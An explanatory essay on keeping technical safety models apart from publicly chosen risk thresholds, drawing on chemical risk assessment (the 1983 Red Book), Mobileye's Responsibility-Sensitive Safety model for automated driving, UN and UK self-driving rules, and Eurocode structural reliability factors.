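# Separating technical safety models from publicly set risk thresholds

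## What is a safety model, and what is left for someone else to decide?

A safety model is a method, formula or test that turns facts about a system into a statement about its safety. Engineers use such models to estimate how likely a bridge is to fall, and toxicologists use them to estimate how many cancers a chemical would cause at a given dose. Neither estimate determines how many collapses or cancers people should accept. In many fields a public authority decides that separately by setting a risk threshold, the level of estimated risk above which it will not accept an activity. Some form of this division exists in building codes, emissions law, nuclear power, aviation, food safety and standards for automated driving. Whether it could work for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, is a newer question. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum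 and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is because limits on frontier AI mostly apply to what a model can do and only indirectly to risk.

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Ziosi and colleagues take a definition like this from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. They contrast it with the general management standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including welcome ones. The narrower definition suits a discussion of who may expose others to danger.

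### A footbridge and two towns

Suppose an engineering firm designs a footbridge, and two towns, Aldbrook and Fenby, each consider building it. The firm's model is simple. The bridge falls if a crowd heavier than the design load gathers on it and a main cable then gives way. The firm puts the yearly chance of such a crowd at 1 in 500, and the chance that a cable fails under it at 1 in 100. Multiplied together, these give the yearly probability of failure:

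1/500 × 1/100 = 1/50,000

The firm adds that a collapse under a full crowd would probably kill about 20 people. The likelihood and severity together make up the risk estimate, which is the model's output.

The estimated yearly chance of a fatal collapse is 1 in 50,000. Aldbrook's council will open a bridge only if that chance is no higher than 1 in 10,000, so Aldbrook builds. Fenby's council has set its limit at 1 in 100,000, so Fenby refuses. Both councils have done the arithmetic correctly, and the engineers have nothing to correct. Perhaps Fenby lost people in an earlier collapse, or already has a good road bridge nearby and would gain little from another. These reasons depend on what a town values and what it can afford, which more load testing would not settle.

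### Assumptions and thresholds

A free parameter is a quantity that a safety model uses but does not determine. The councils' thresholds are free parameters compared with the model's output, while assumptions are free parameters used to calculate it. For example, calculating a safe following distance for a car requires a figure for how hard the car ahead might brake. Given that figure, the distance follows from physics. But drivers brake gently on most days and very hard on a few, and physics does not determine which days to plan for. Assuming a harder stop means longer gaps and fewer collisions, but also fewer cars on the road.

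The assumptions in a safety model can be partly political, as the threshold is. In the footbridge example, if the firm had put the chance of a dangerous crowd at 1 in 2,000, its estimate would have been 1 in 200,000, and both towns would have built. If it had put the chance at 1 in 50, the estimate would have been 1 in 5,000, and both would have refused. Whoever picks the crowd figure can therefore decide the outcome without changing either council's threshold. The firm can establish part of that figure by counting people. The rest is a choice about how cautious to be, such as whether to plan for an ordinary summer or for a once-in-a-generation festival that fills the deck.

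The same thing happens with real chemicals. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators usually call the Red Book, gives an example. Scientists used three mathematical models to estimate the dose of dimethylnitrosamine, a carcinogen, that would give cancer to one rat in a million. The models gave 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. An authority with a fixed threshold of one in a million would therefore allow ninety times as much dimethylnitrosamine under the most permissive model as under the strictest.

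More data would not easily have settled which model was right. Laboratories give animals high doses, because low ones produce too few tumours to count, and then extend the dose-response curve down to the doses people encounter. According to the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, the first chapter of the Red Book, several curves fit the animal results reasonably well and diverge only below the range of the experiment. Even the largest study then on record, with 24,000 animals, could measure only the dose that raised tumour incidence by 1%, while regulators often cared about risks a thousand times smaller. Biology ruled out some curves as implausible, but several remained. A scientist might sincerely regard choosing among them as informed scientific judgement, while an official might regard the same choice as a decision about how cautious to be.

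### The Red Book and the quarrel behind it

Congress had asked the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies, for advice because decisions about toxic chemicals had become bitterly controversial. Lawmakers had passed many health and environmental statutes in the 1970s, while laboratories kept finding more chemicals that might be harmful. According to the National Academies' *Introduction* to the report, scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents with cancer in humans, but about 1,500 substances had reported effects in animals. Most decisions therefore rested on inference. Companies knew which of them would pay for a rule, but nobody could identify the people it would save.

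One of the main disputes was over benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. According to The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, issued an emergency standard in 1977 that cut the permitted exposure from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA's policy was to hold carcinogens to the lowest feasible level. Such a policy requires evidence of a hazard and a judgement of what industry can manage, but not an estimate of how many workers would fall ill at either limit. The American Petroleum Institute challenged the standard in court, and the Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. OSHA officials took the ruling to mean that they should quantify risks wherever the data allowed.

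Critics also attacked the estimates that agencies did produce. *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, the third chapter of the National Academies' report, lists their complaints. The most serious was that regulators decided whether to restrict a substance before assessing it, then overstated or understated its danger to fit the decision. Others complained that different agencies judged the same hazard by different criteria.

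Several reformers wanted to move scientific judgments out of the regulatory agencies. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed a "science court" in which impartial scientists would hear expert advocates and rule only on the facts. In 1979 the American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, called for a central panel of scientists whose findings an agency would have to rebut if it disagreed. A bill that Representative William Wampler introduced in 1980 went further and proposed a National Science Council of 15 full-time members whose decisions on disputed science would bind regulators. The closest thing to a trial of these ideas was a board of three independent scientists that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convened to judge the sweetener aspartame. The parties argued at length over who should sit on the board, the process took more than a year, and the head of the FDA then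 rejected the board's conclusion.

The Research Council's committee began work in October 1981 and reported in early 1983. Its lasting contribution was to define risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment uses the available facts to describe the harm a hazard may do, in up to four steps: finding out whether a substance causes a given illness, relating the dose to the probability of illness, estimating how much of the substance people take in, and combining these into a description of the risk and its uncertainty. Risk management weighs the possible responses and chooses one, taking account of engineering, cost, law and politics. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable is part of management because it requires a value judgement. In the footbridge example, the firm assesses the risk and the council manages it.

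The committee urged agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between the two. In "Recommendations", the closing chapter of the National Academies report, it warned that if outsiders even suspected that the cost of a rule had influenced the science, the assessment would lose credibility and the decision might lose legitimacy. But it declined to recommend moving assessment into a separate organisation.

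The National Academies committee had practical reasons for keeping assessors and regulators in the same institution. Assessors need to know which controls regulators are considering before they can calculate the exposure that would remain, and regulators need to hear from assessors how uncertain an estimate is. The committee had seen the two groups fall out of step when they worked in different institutions, and it cited its own parent body as one example. Its more interesting argument was that choices about caution run all through an assessment, so moving the assessors would only move those choices to another body, which would then have to become politically accountable too.

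For example, a panel of outside scientists objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) assessments of airborne carcinogens, partly because the staff used a single model to extrapolate from high doses to low. The panel considered this a scientific error, but the staff replied, in effect, that science could not settle the point and that the agency had chosen the cautious option as a matter of policy. Reorganising the agency would not have settled which side was right.

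To make the assumptions explicit, the committee wanted a detailed written assessment before any significant decision. It also wanted uniform "inference guidelines" that would specify in advance which method to use where evidence was lacking. For instance, a guideline might name the extrapolation model so that nobody could choose one to suit a particular chemical.

The committee's rejection of separate organisations rests on limited evidence. It compared arrangements at four agencies and found no structure clearly better than the others, but it had few data and no accepted measure of quality, and it relied heavily on its members' own experience. It also admitted that any forecast about reorganisation was a matter of judgement. This is a reason not to expect much from reorganisation, but it is weaker evidence that separate bodies could never work, particularly in fields where the models are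 better tested than models of cancer risk at low doses were in 1983.

The report came out when the EPA needed a process it could defend. Bernard Goldstein recounts that soon afterwards the Reagan administration replaced the agency's head, Anne Gorsuch, with William Ruckelshaus, at a time when many people believed that the agency bent science to political ends. According to EPA's own history of its risk work, the agency has built the Red Book's principles into its practice ever since. Even so, *The Idea of Risk Characterization*, from a 1996 National Academies follow-up report, describes continuing dissatisfaction and controversy. The 1983 committee had expected this, since people who dislike a decision seldom like it better because the calculation behind it is cleaner.

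### Three roles

The work of assessment and management can be divided among three roles. The threshold-setter decides how much risk is acceptable, the evaluator estimates the risk, and the verifier independently checks that estimate. For the footbridge, the council sets the threshold, the engineering firm estimates the risk, and a second engineer with no stake in the contract repeats the calculations and checks the source of the crowd figure.

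One organisation can hold more than one role. The American agencies of the 1970s often both set the threshold and evaluated the risk, and this combination made their critics suspicious. In other fields, the company that makes the product evaluates the risk because it has the data and the test equipment, but it also has an interest in finding that the risk is low.

The verifier matters most where the evaluator has something to gain. The Red Book's proposal for review panels, which would check the risk estimate but have no say over the threshold, is still a useful description of the verifier's job. The National Academies committee wanted the panels to consist of scientists from outside the agency who had no substantial stake in the substance under review and had taken no public position on it. They could see all the underlying data on request, and would report in writing before the agency announced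 its plans, since agencies rarely welcome criticism of the basis for a plan they have already announced. Their verdict would not bind the agency, which would remain answerable for its decision but would have to respond to serious criticism. The committee thought much of the benefit would come before any review began, because assessors take more care when they expect expert scrutiny.

### The case for separation

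The first argument is about democratic legitimacy. A firm that can calculate the chance of a collapse has no special knowledge of how much danger the people of Fenby should accept in return for a shorter walk. The residents bear the risk and pay for the bridge, and they can vote out a council that chooses badly. The argument is stronger when costs and benefits fall unequally on different groups, as the National Research Council committee observed they do with chemicals. If the evaluator also sets the threshold, it settles a dispute between those groups, perhaps without anyone noticing.

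This argument works only if the public choices within the assumptions are also visible. A council that votes on 1 in 100,000 without hearing about the crowd figure has made less of the decision than it thinks. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can remove all value judgements from the technical side.

Separation also makes results comparable. If engineers everywhere use the same model and the same rules for its inputs, 1 in 50,000 means the same in Aldbrook as in Fenby, and a third town can use the estimate without repeating the work. If each firm shaded its estimate to suit the local council, nobody could learn anything about the bridges from the numbers. In a similar case, a panel of government scientists produced one assessment of formaldehyde for all four American agencies. The National Academies committee judged that the panel had worked well and that the scientific community had accepted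 its findings. The agencies did not then act in parallel, but the committee did not fault them, because agencies could have good reasons for responding differently to the same risk.

Finally, engineers can improve a model without reopening the political agreement on a threshold. Suppose new tests show that the cables are stronger than the firm had assumed, and the estimate drops to 1 in 120,000. Fenby can now open its bridge under its existing threshold, without a new vote. Political agreement is slow and difficult to reach, whereas measurements improve all the time, so it makes sense to update the model more often than the threshold.

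The benefit depends on revising the model only in response to evidence. In 1980, OSHA adopted general rules for identifying and classifying carcinogens. By the time the Red Book was published, OSHA's new leadership was already considering changes to them. The Red Book attributed both the original rules and the proposed changes to the policy leanings of the agency's leaders at the time. An agency that revises its model for such reasons changes the level of protection, even if every published threshold stays the same.

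## How does a formal model of safe driving leave its numbers to regulators?

Engineers can predict how a car will stop much more reliably than toxicologists can predict the effect of a low dose of a carcinogen, so automated driving is a favourable case for separating a technical model from the public choices around it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a model with this separation, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three researchers worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS is a set of mathematical rules that determine when a car is too close to other road users and what it must then do. The rules depend on quantities such as response times and braking rates, which the researchers wanted regulators to set.

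Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues preferred a formal model because they thought that proving safety by counting crashes would take too long. American drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, which is about 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour. Testing a self-driving car over that distance would prove little, since a car as dangerous as a human driver has a better than one-in-three chance of completing it without a fatal crash. They also assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer than people, which raises the distance to 30 billion miles. Any change to the planning software would mean starting the count again.

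That factor of a thousand is itself a risk threshold. The researchers picked this starting value themselves, based on the record of airbags and on aviation standards, even though the model is meant to leave its numbers to regulators.

### The rules and the proof

RSS starts from five familiar rules of driving. Drivers must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on their right of way when another driver fails to give it. They must also take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another.

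To make these rules precise, the model defines a safe distance along the road and another across it. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* explains that a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are close lengthwise, but in no danger as long as neither drifts sideways. When a situation becomes dangerous, the cars involved must make a "proper response". A car following another on a single-lane road may keep accelerating, up to a limit, during a short response time. It must then brake at or above a set rate until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off again while the distance is unsafe.

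The proof that such a car never hits the one in front is by induction. It shows that each stretch of driving ends in a state where the same argument applies again. The car sets off when the distance is safe, and no crash can happen while it remains safe. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car begins its proper response at that instant, and the safe distance is by definition long enough for the response to succeed. So the car either regains a safe distance or stops without hitting anything and waits until the distance is safe. The researchers extended the argument to sideways movement, junctions and pedestrians, and concluded that there would be no collisions if everyone complied. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later proved the lengthwise part using a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof.

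Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim only that a compliant car never causes an accident, and the model itself defines what counts as causing one. The car can still be hit. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it, and they remark that it could obey a rule against getting boxed in only by staying parked.

### How far behind is far enough?

The formula for the minimum following distance combines physics with assumptions about other drivers. Suppose that a car is travelling at speed v_r behind another at speed v_f. The front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that the model assumes of it, and stops after v_f²/(2·b_max). The rear car takes a response time ρ to react. In the worst case it accelerates throughout that time at a, the highest rate allowed, so it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ·a. It then brakes at b_min, the weakest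 braking that counts as a proper response, and covers another (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) before it stops. To avoid a collision, the gap at the start must be at least the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

d = [v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)]₊

The plus sign after the bracket means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s before it brakes. The front car stops in 56.3 m. If b_min is 4 m/s², the rear car needs another 124 m to stop, and the safe gap is about 83 m. If b_min is 6 m/s², the rear car needs another 82.7 m, and the safe gap falls to about 42 m.

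The table also includes two other values of b_max. The last column gives the maximum number of cars per hour that one lane could carry if every car were 5 m long and kept exactly the minimum gap.

| b_min (m/s²) | b_max (m/s²) | Minimum gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 83 m | 1,200 |
| 6 | 8 | 42 m | 2,300 |
| 6 | 10 | 53 m | 1,900 |
| 6 | no limit | 98 m | 1,000 |

Changing b_min from 4 to 6 m/s² nearly doubles the capacity of the road. The longer gap delays everyone in the resulting queue, including people who will never own a self-driving car, while the shorter gap harms fewer people but much more severely. Suppose that a car keeps the shorter gap of 42 m, but its worn brakes can manage only 4 m/s². If the car in front makes an emergency stop, the rear car hits it at about 18 m/s, or 65 km/h. The victims include the people in the front car, who had no say in how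 closely the other car followed. A higher b_min also requires the rear car to brake harder whenever it responds, which is unpleasant for its passengers and risky for anyone close behind.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulation should set the parameters, because physics cannot determine how much delay a given reduction in crashes is worth. They pointed to the extreme case in the table's last row, where b_max has no limit and a car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still. They also expected the values to differ between robots and human drivers, and between dry, wet and icy roads.

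### Who has filled in the numbers?

Mobileye's guide to applying RSS gives regulators a smaller role than the original paper did. It says that industry and standards bodies should settle the values through discussion, "likely facilitated by regulators". *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, a brochure from Mobileye's parent company, Intel, says the variables can be adjusted to values that each country's society and regulators will accept. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". None of these three documents specifies who would decide if the parties disagreed.

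Standards bodies adopted the idea but left most of the choice open. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions that a safety model for automated driving must make about other road users. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) describes these as limits on speed, acceleration, braking, heading, sideways drift and response time. The situation determines which assumptions are relevant. When a car follows another road user, the only one is how hard the road user in front might brake, while there are nine for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Each limit should cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and occurring at a credible or measurable rate.

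The standard does not fix the values. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard is explicitly a minimum set of assumptions, which regulators or manufacturers would need to refine. If no regulator acts, the manufacturer decides how hard to assume the car in front might brake.

China adopted RSS more directly. According to Mobileye, the China ITS Industry Alliance approved a standard, T/ITS 0116-2019, that uses the model to define the minimum safe distance, the dangerous situation and the proper response. The "T" marks it as an association standard, which companies follow voluntarily. The standard gave the form of the model some official standing, but it fell short of the regulation that the Mobileye researchers had asked for.

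### Can traffic data supply the values?

If regulators do not choose the numbers, engineers might try to measure them. Certad and colleagues did this using drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings last nearly three hours and show 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program searched them for four of the situations in IEEE 2846 and took the most extreme value it found for each kind of behaviour as the limit. In the 328 cases where a vehicle had a car behind it, the hardest braking was about 2 m/s².

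That is a quarter of the figure in the worked example. For two cars at 50 km/h, with b_min at 4 m/s² and the other values as before, the RSS formula gives a minimum gap of 25 m if b_max is 8 m/s² and zero if it is 2 m/s². The measurement is correct, but probably nobody had to make an emergency stop during those three hours, and a limit taken from ordinary traffic leaves out the event the gap is meant for. A longer recording would catch more hard stops, but someone would still have to decide how rare a stop to plan for, as with the crowd on the footbridge.

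*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how other vehicles will move, infers the limits on braking and acceleration from the recent movements of the traffic around it. This accounts for rain, heavy lorries and aggressive drivers, and makes the model less overcautious. But the assumptions then depend on how people already drive. If people in a city brake late and hard, the inferred limits will reflect that, even though no public body has decided whether cars there should leave more room.

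Simulation can show how each choice of values would affect safety and traffic. Certad and colleagues describe a study that tried many combinations of RSS parameters in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and found that assertive driving could achieve the highest utility while staying within the safety limits. A regulator could use such results to rule out values that are worse than others for both safety and traffic. Choosing among the remaining values means trading one against the other, and that decision belongs to whoever has the authority to make it.

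### The competent and careful driver

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, puts numbers on the behaviour expected of a driver. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and requires them to avoid collisions that a competent and careful human driver could have avoided. The regulation includes a model of that driver. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes at no more than 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If the model driver would have crashed in a given test, the automated system is allowed to crash too. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to what the Mobileye researchers wanted, because governments agreed on the figures and published them.

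Newer and broader rules have moved away from fixed figures. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan developed the technical regulation together. The accompanying UN Regulation, which Britain expected to take effect in early 2027, requires an automated system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", but only "as a general concept".

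Manufacturers have to give that concept a precise meaning. Under a proposed explanation of the clause in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they should explain how they determine and apply the standard, taking national differences into account, and no single approach is presumed better than another. A manufacturer might compare its system with a reference driver like the one in Regulation 157, or with a list of good driving behaviours. In a March 2026 report available on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

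This nearly reverses the division of labour in RSS, where a company wrote the formula and invited public authorities to supply the numbers. Under the UN rules, public authorities write a standard in words, and each company proposes both the method and the numbers, which officials then assess. Methods can improve without a new treaty negotiation, but some of the comparability that separation was supposed to bring is lost, since two manufacturers can satisfy the same words with different model drivers. National rules may restore some of that comparability. Xinhua reported that China was preparing mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements for cars that drive themselves, whether or not a person must be ready to take over.

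In 2022, Britain's law commissions, which advise on legal reform, reported on three possible safety standards for self-driving cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed beyond that. Despite their legal expertise and extensive evidence, the commissions treated the level of safety as a political decision and recommended that a minister set the standard.

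Parliament narrowed that decision in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires principles aimed at making self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and improving road safety overall. In June 2026 the Department for Transport, in *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposed that the cars need only match such drivers. This is still more demanding than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had considered this standard unambitious for machines with better sensors than people. The department replied that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that setting one could delay cars that would save lives.

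The department also considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but the draft instead sets out ten principles of behaviour, such as responding to hazards early and adapting to the weather. The department expected British trials to be too small to yield statistically significant results for some years, and it pointed out that crash rates vary between types of road and that police records have gaps. Crash figures also arrive only after the cars are on the road, too late to inform a minister's decision on whether to allow them.

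These are good reasons for not relying on a crash target at authorisation, but weaker reasons for having no target at all. The department itself cites research by Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles than human drivers would have had. A large fleet can therefore produce useful figures on injuries within a few years, if not yet on deaths. The Act already requires the minister to report on the performance of self-driving cars every year, so a public target could at least guide those reviews.

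### What the form of the model decides

RSS separates the technical model from the risk threshold less completely than its adjustable parameters suggest. The footbridge model produced a probability, which each town compared with its own limit. Building codes similarly set reliability targets for structures. RSS only classifies a distance as safe or unsafe, so the tolerated risk is implicit in the parameters. A regulator who sets b_max at 8 m/s² accepts the crashes that happen when someone brakes harder, but the formula doesn't estimate how many crashes or deaths there will be. To make an informed choice, the regulator would need a separate estimate of how often drivers brake harder than b_max with another car at the minimum distance behind them.

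The form of the model also determines who is to blame. In RSS, responsibility for a crash belongs to whoever failed to make the proper response. Changing the parameters changes how hard a driver must brake, but it does not add duties that the model leaves out. For instance, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a front car to speed up a little when another approached fast from behind. They left this duty out because it could conflict with the duty to brake for a car ahead. The computer could then no longer deal with the other cars one at a time, and the proof would need a different technique. A court might leave out the same duty, but it would decide based on what it thought drivers owe one another, not on what made the calculation easier.

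*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a formal logic of obligations and permissions, argues that where the line belongs between assertive driving, which RSS permits, and aggressive driving, which it forbids, depends on what a particular society accepts. The Mobileye researchers would largely agree. They present RSS as one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and they acknowledge that courts revise the meaning of "reasonable" over time.

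Mobileye concedes that its rules can give an odd result at a junction. A car without priority may pull out so late that only the car with priority can prevent a crash. If the car with priority then fails to brake properly, it may get all the blame under RSS, though most people would also blame the driver who pulled out. Mobileye's defence is that the rules err on the strict side for the self-driving car, so it is never cleared under RSS when people would hold it responsible. This is a good answer for someone programming a car, but it is less satisfactory for a court dividing up damages, because putting more blame on one car leaves less for the other driver.

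Another objection is that the car may not know enough about other vehicles or the road. The proof assumes that it knows the distance and speed of other vehicles, but Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that sensors make errors and that a car's own braking varies with its tyres, brake temperature, the slope and the road surface. The car in front may also have better brakes than the model assumes. If every value were set to its worst case, the car would keep gaps suited to an icy hill even on a dry, flat road, and few people would want such a car. They write that choosing a milder "worst case" that holds only most of the time "simply buries the problem".

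The Mobileye researchers reply that RSS deals only with decisions, and that engineers can test perception separately. They propose at least two independent sensing systems. If each misses something dangerous in one hour out of about 30,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss it in roughly one hour out of a billion. Testers can check the first rate with recorded data, but the second is too low to check. The calculation depends heavily on independence, however, and heavy rain or thick fog could impair both systems together. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, each with its own strict limits and its own proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly recognised which category it is in. This makes the gaps between cars more practical, but somebody has to choose many more values.

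Mobileye has a commercial interest in the model. A standard based on RSS would suit Mobileye because it already builds its cars around the model, and a definition under which a compliant car never causes an accident would help any manufacturer facing a claim for damages. Letting regulators set the parameters' values reduces this conflict of interest, but Mobileye still chose which parameters the model has.

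The formula is public, so outsiders can check it. Koopman and colleagues, two of whom worked at a separate safety company and one at Intel, found a case it misses. The original derivation compares the places where the two cars come to rest, and assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. If the rear car has the better brakes, it can stop short of the front car's final position and still hit it on the way. This is partly why the Aachen figures gave a gap of zero. In the half second before the rear car reacts, it is speeding up while the front car slows down, so two cars with no gap between them would collide at once. With their proposed correction, the minimum gap in that example, at 50 km/h, is about 2 m. The correction doesn't change the assumptions about how hard a driver might brake, and the result still depends heavily on them.

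## How do building codes separate the engineering method from the level of safety?

Structural codes are rules for making buildings and bridges strong enough. Unlike RSS, the method behind a modern structural code estimates a probability of failure. Engineers have used such codes for more than forty years, so there is a record of who chose the limits on that probability and how.

### Strength, load and the reliability index

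A beam fails if the load on it exceeds its strength, but nobody knows either one exactly. Steel varies from batch to batch, builders miss dimensions by a few millimetres, and nobody can predict exactly how heavy the worst snowfall of the next 50 years will be. Engineers therefore treat the strength R and the load S as random quantities, each with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean.

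The reliability index, β, expresses the average margin between strength and load in units of the margin's own uncertainty:

β = (μ_R − μ_S)/√(σ_R² + σ_S²)

This assumes that strength and load vary independently. If both also follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean.

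Suppose a beam has a mean strength of 200, the heaviest load it will carry in 50 years has a mean of 100, and both have a standard deviation of 20. The margin between strength and load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 28.3, so β, the ratio of the two, is about 3.5 and the probability of failure is about 2 in 10,000. If the load were less predictable, with a standard deviation of 30, β would fall to 2.8 and the probability of failure would rise to about 28 in 10,000, even though the mean strength and mean load would be the same.

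To meet a stricter target, the engineer has to make the beam stronger. With both standard deviations at 20, three common targets require these mean strengths:

| Target β | Mean strength needed | Probability of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 193 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 3.8 | 207 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 4.3 | 222 | 1 in 120,000 |

Raising the target reliability index from 3.8 to 4.3 takes about 7% more strength and makes the calculated probability of failure more than eight times smaller. That reduction depends on the bell curve still being accurate far out in its tails, where there is hardly any data.

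### Factors instead of probabilities

An engineer designing an ordinary office block never calculates β. The committee that writes the code does so in advance and supplies two kinds of multiplier. Load factors, written γ, increase the loads, and resistance factors, written φ, reduce the strength. A design passes if

φR_n ≥ γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + …

R_n is the nominal strength, which the engineer calculates from the dimensions and the specified material. The Qs are the effects of nominal loads, such as the weight of the building (the dead load) and of the people and furniture in it (the live load).

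The example beam shows how such factors can build in a safety target. When β is 3.8, the most likely failure combines an unusually heavy load with an unusually weak beam, with load and strength both at about 154. That is 1.54 times the mean load and 0.74 times the mean strength. An engineer who checks that 0.74 times the mean strength is at least 1.54 times the mean load will end up with nearly the same beam, without needing to know β. For a target of 4.3, the factors become 0.73 and 1.61.

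The factors in real codes are usually milder, because they apply to nominal values that are already cautious. In *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, published in 1980 by the National Bureau of Standards, a US federal laboratory, Bruce Ellingwood and three other engineers derived a common set of load factors for all building materials. Their factors were 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load, which is harder to predict. If the dead load is 50 and the live load is 30, the member must resist 108. With a resistance factor of 0.9, its nominal strength must be at least 120.

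Ellingwood's team needed a target β before it could calculate any factors. It started from existing designs rather than from the risk of failure the public would accept. It calculated β for beams, columns and walls designed under the existing codes, and found values from 1.5 for some metal members in tension to more than 7 for certain masonry walls. It then picked targets typical of designs that the profession considered satisfactory: 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 where wind was involved, and 1.75 for earthquakes.

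Over 50 years, these targets amount to failure probabilities of about 1 in 740 for snow, 1 in 160 for wind and 1 in 25 for earthquakes. The earthquake target is about thirty times as lenient as the snow target, which is hard to defend as a deliberate choice. The National Bureau of Standards team saw the discrepancy and suggested several responses. Engineers could show that their simple wind and earthquake calculations were more cautious than they looked, or that buildings were needlessly strong against gravity. They could also explain why lower safety was appropriate for wind and earthquakes, or raise it. The team kept the existing levels and left the question to "a profession-wide debate".

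Starting from past practice is sensible up to a point. Structures seldom collapse, so people were evidently willing to accept the level of safety that the old rules of thumb produced. But they may not have chosen that level, and most of them didn't know what it was. A good safety record also doesn't show whether the old rules were wastefully strict.

European engineers made a similar choice more recently. *EN 1990 Eurocode* (Formichi, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the committee responsible for Europe's basic structural standard, quotes the conclusions of *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, by Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues. The customary factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.50 for variable ones, and on average they meet a β of 3.8 over 50 years. A formal optimisation instead gave 1.20 for permanent loads, 1.60 for people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for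 snow. Vrouwenvelder and colleagues advised caution about such a large change because the theory was open to question, the existing factors had no bad record, and changing them could be expensive.

### What the Eurocodes leave to each country

The Eurocodes are European standards for structural design. The European Commission started the project in 1975 to remove technical barriers to trade, so that an engineer in Lisbon could use familiar methods to design a bridge for Helsinki. Governments accepted common methods more readily than a common level of safety. The foreword to BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of EN 1990, reserves to national regulators "their right to determine values related to regulatory safety matters at national level". The European Commission's *Application and Use of Eurocodes* (2003) states more directly that setting the level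 of safety "is, and remains, within the competence of the Member States".

The Eurocodes do this through nationally determined parameters, which are values, classes or procedures that the common text leaves open. Each country publishes its choices in a National Annex, which may not change the rest of the standard. The European Commission told governments to stay within the recommended range where the Eurocodes give one, and encouraged them to depart from the recommendations as rarely as possible.

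Countries can choose the rule for combining loads. The simplest rule applies the full factors, 1.35 to the permanent load and 1.50 to the live load, so a member with a permanent load of 50 and a live load of 30 must resist 112.5. An alternative rule makes two checks, each with a reduction on one of the loads, and uses the more demanding result. With the Eurocode's recommended reductions, the same member must resist only about 102. A country can therefore lower the required strength by 9% through a choice that looks purely technical. Croce, Formichi and Landi (2022), in *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990*, compared the permitted rules and found that they give different levels of reliability.

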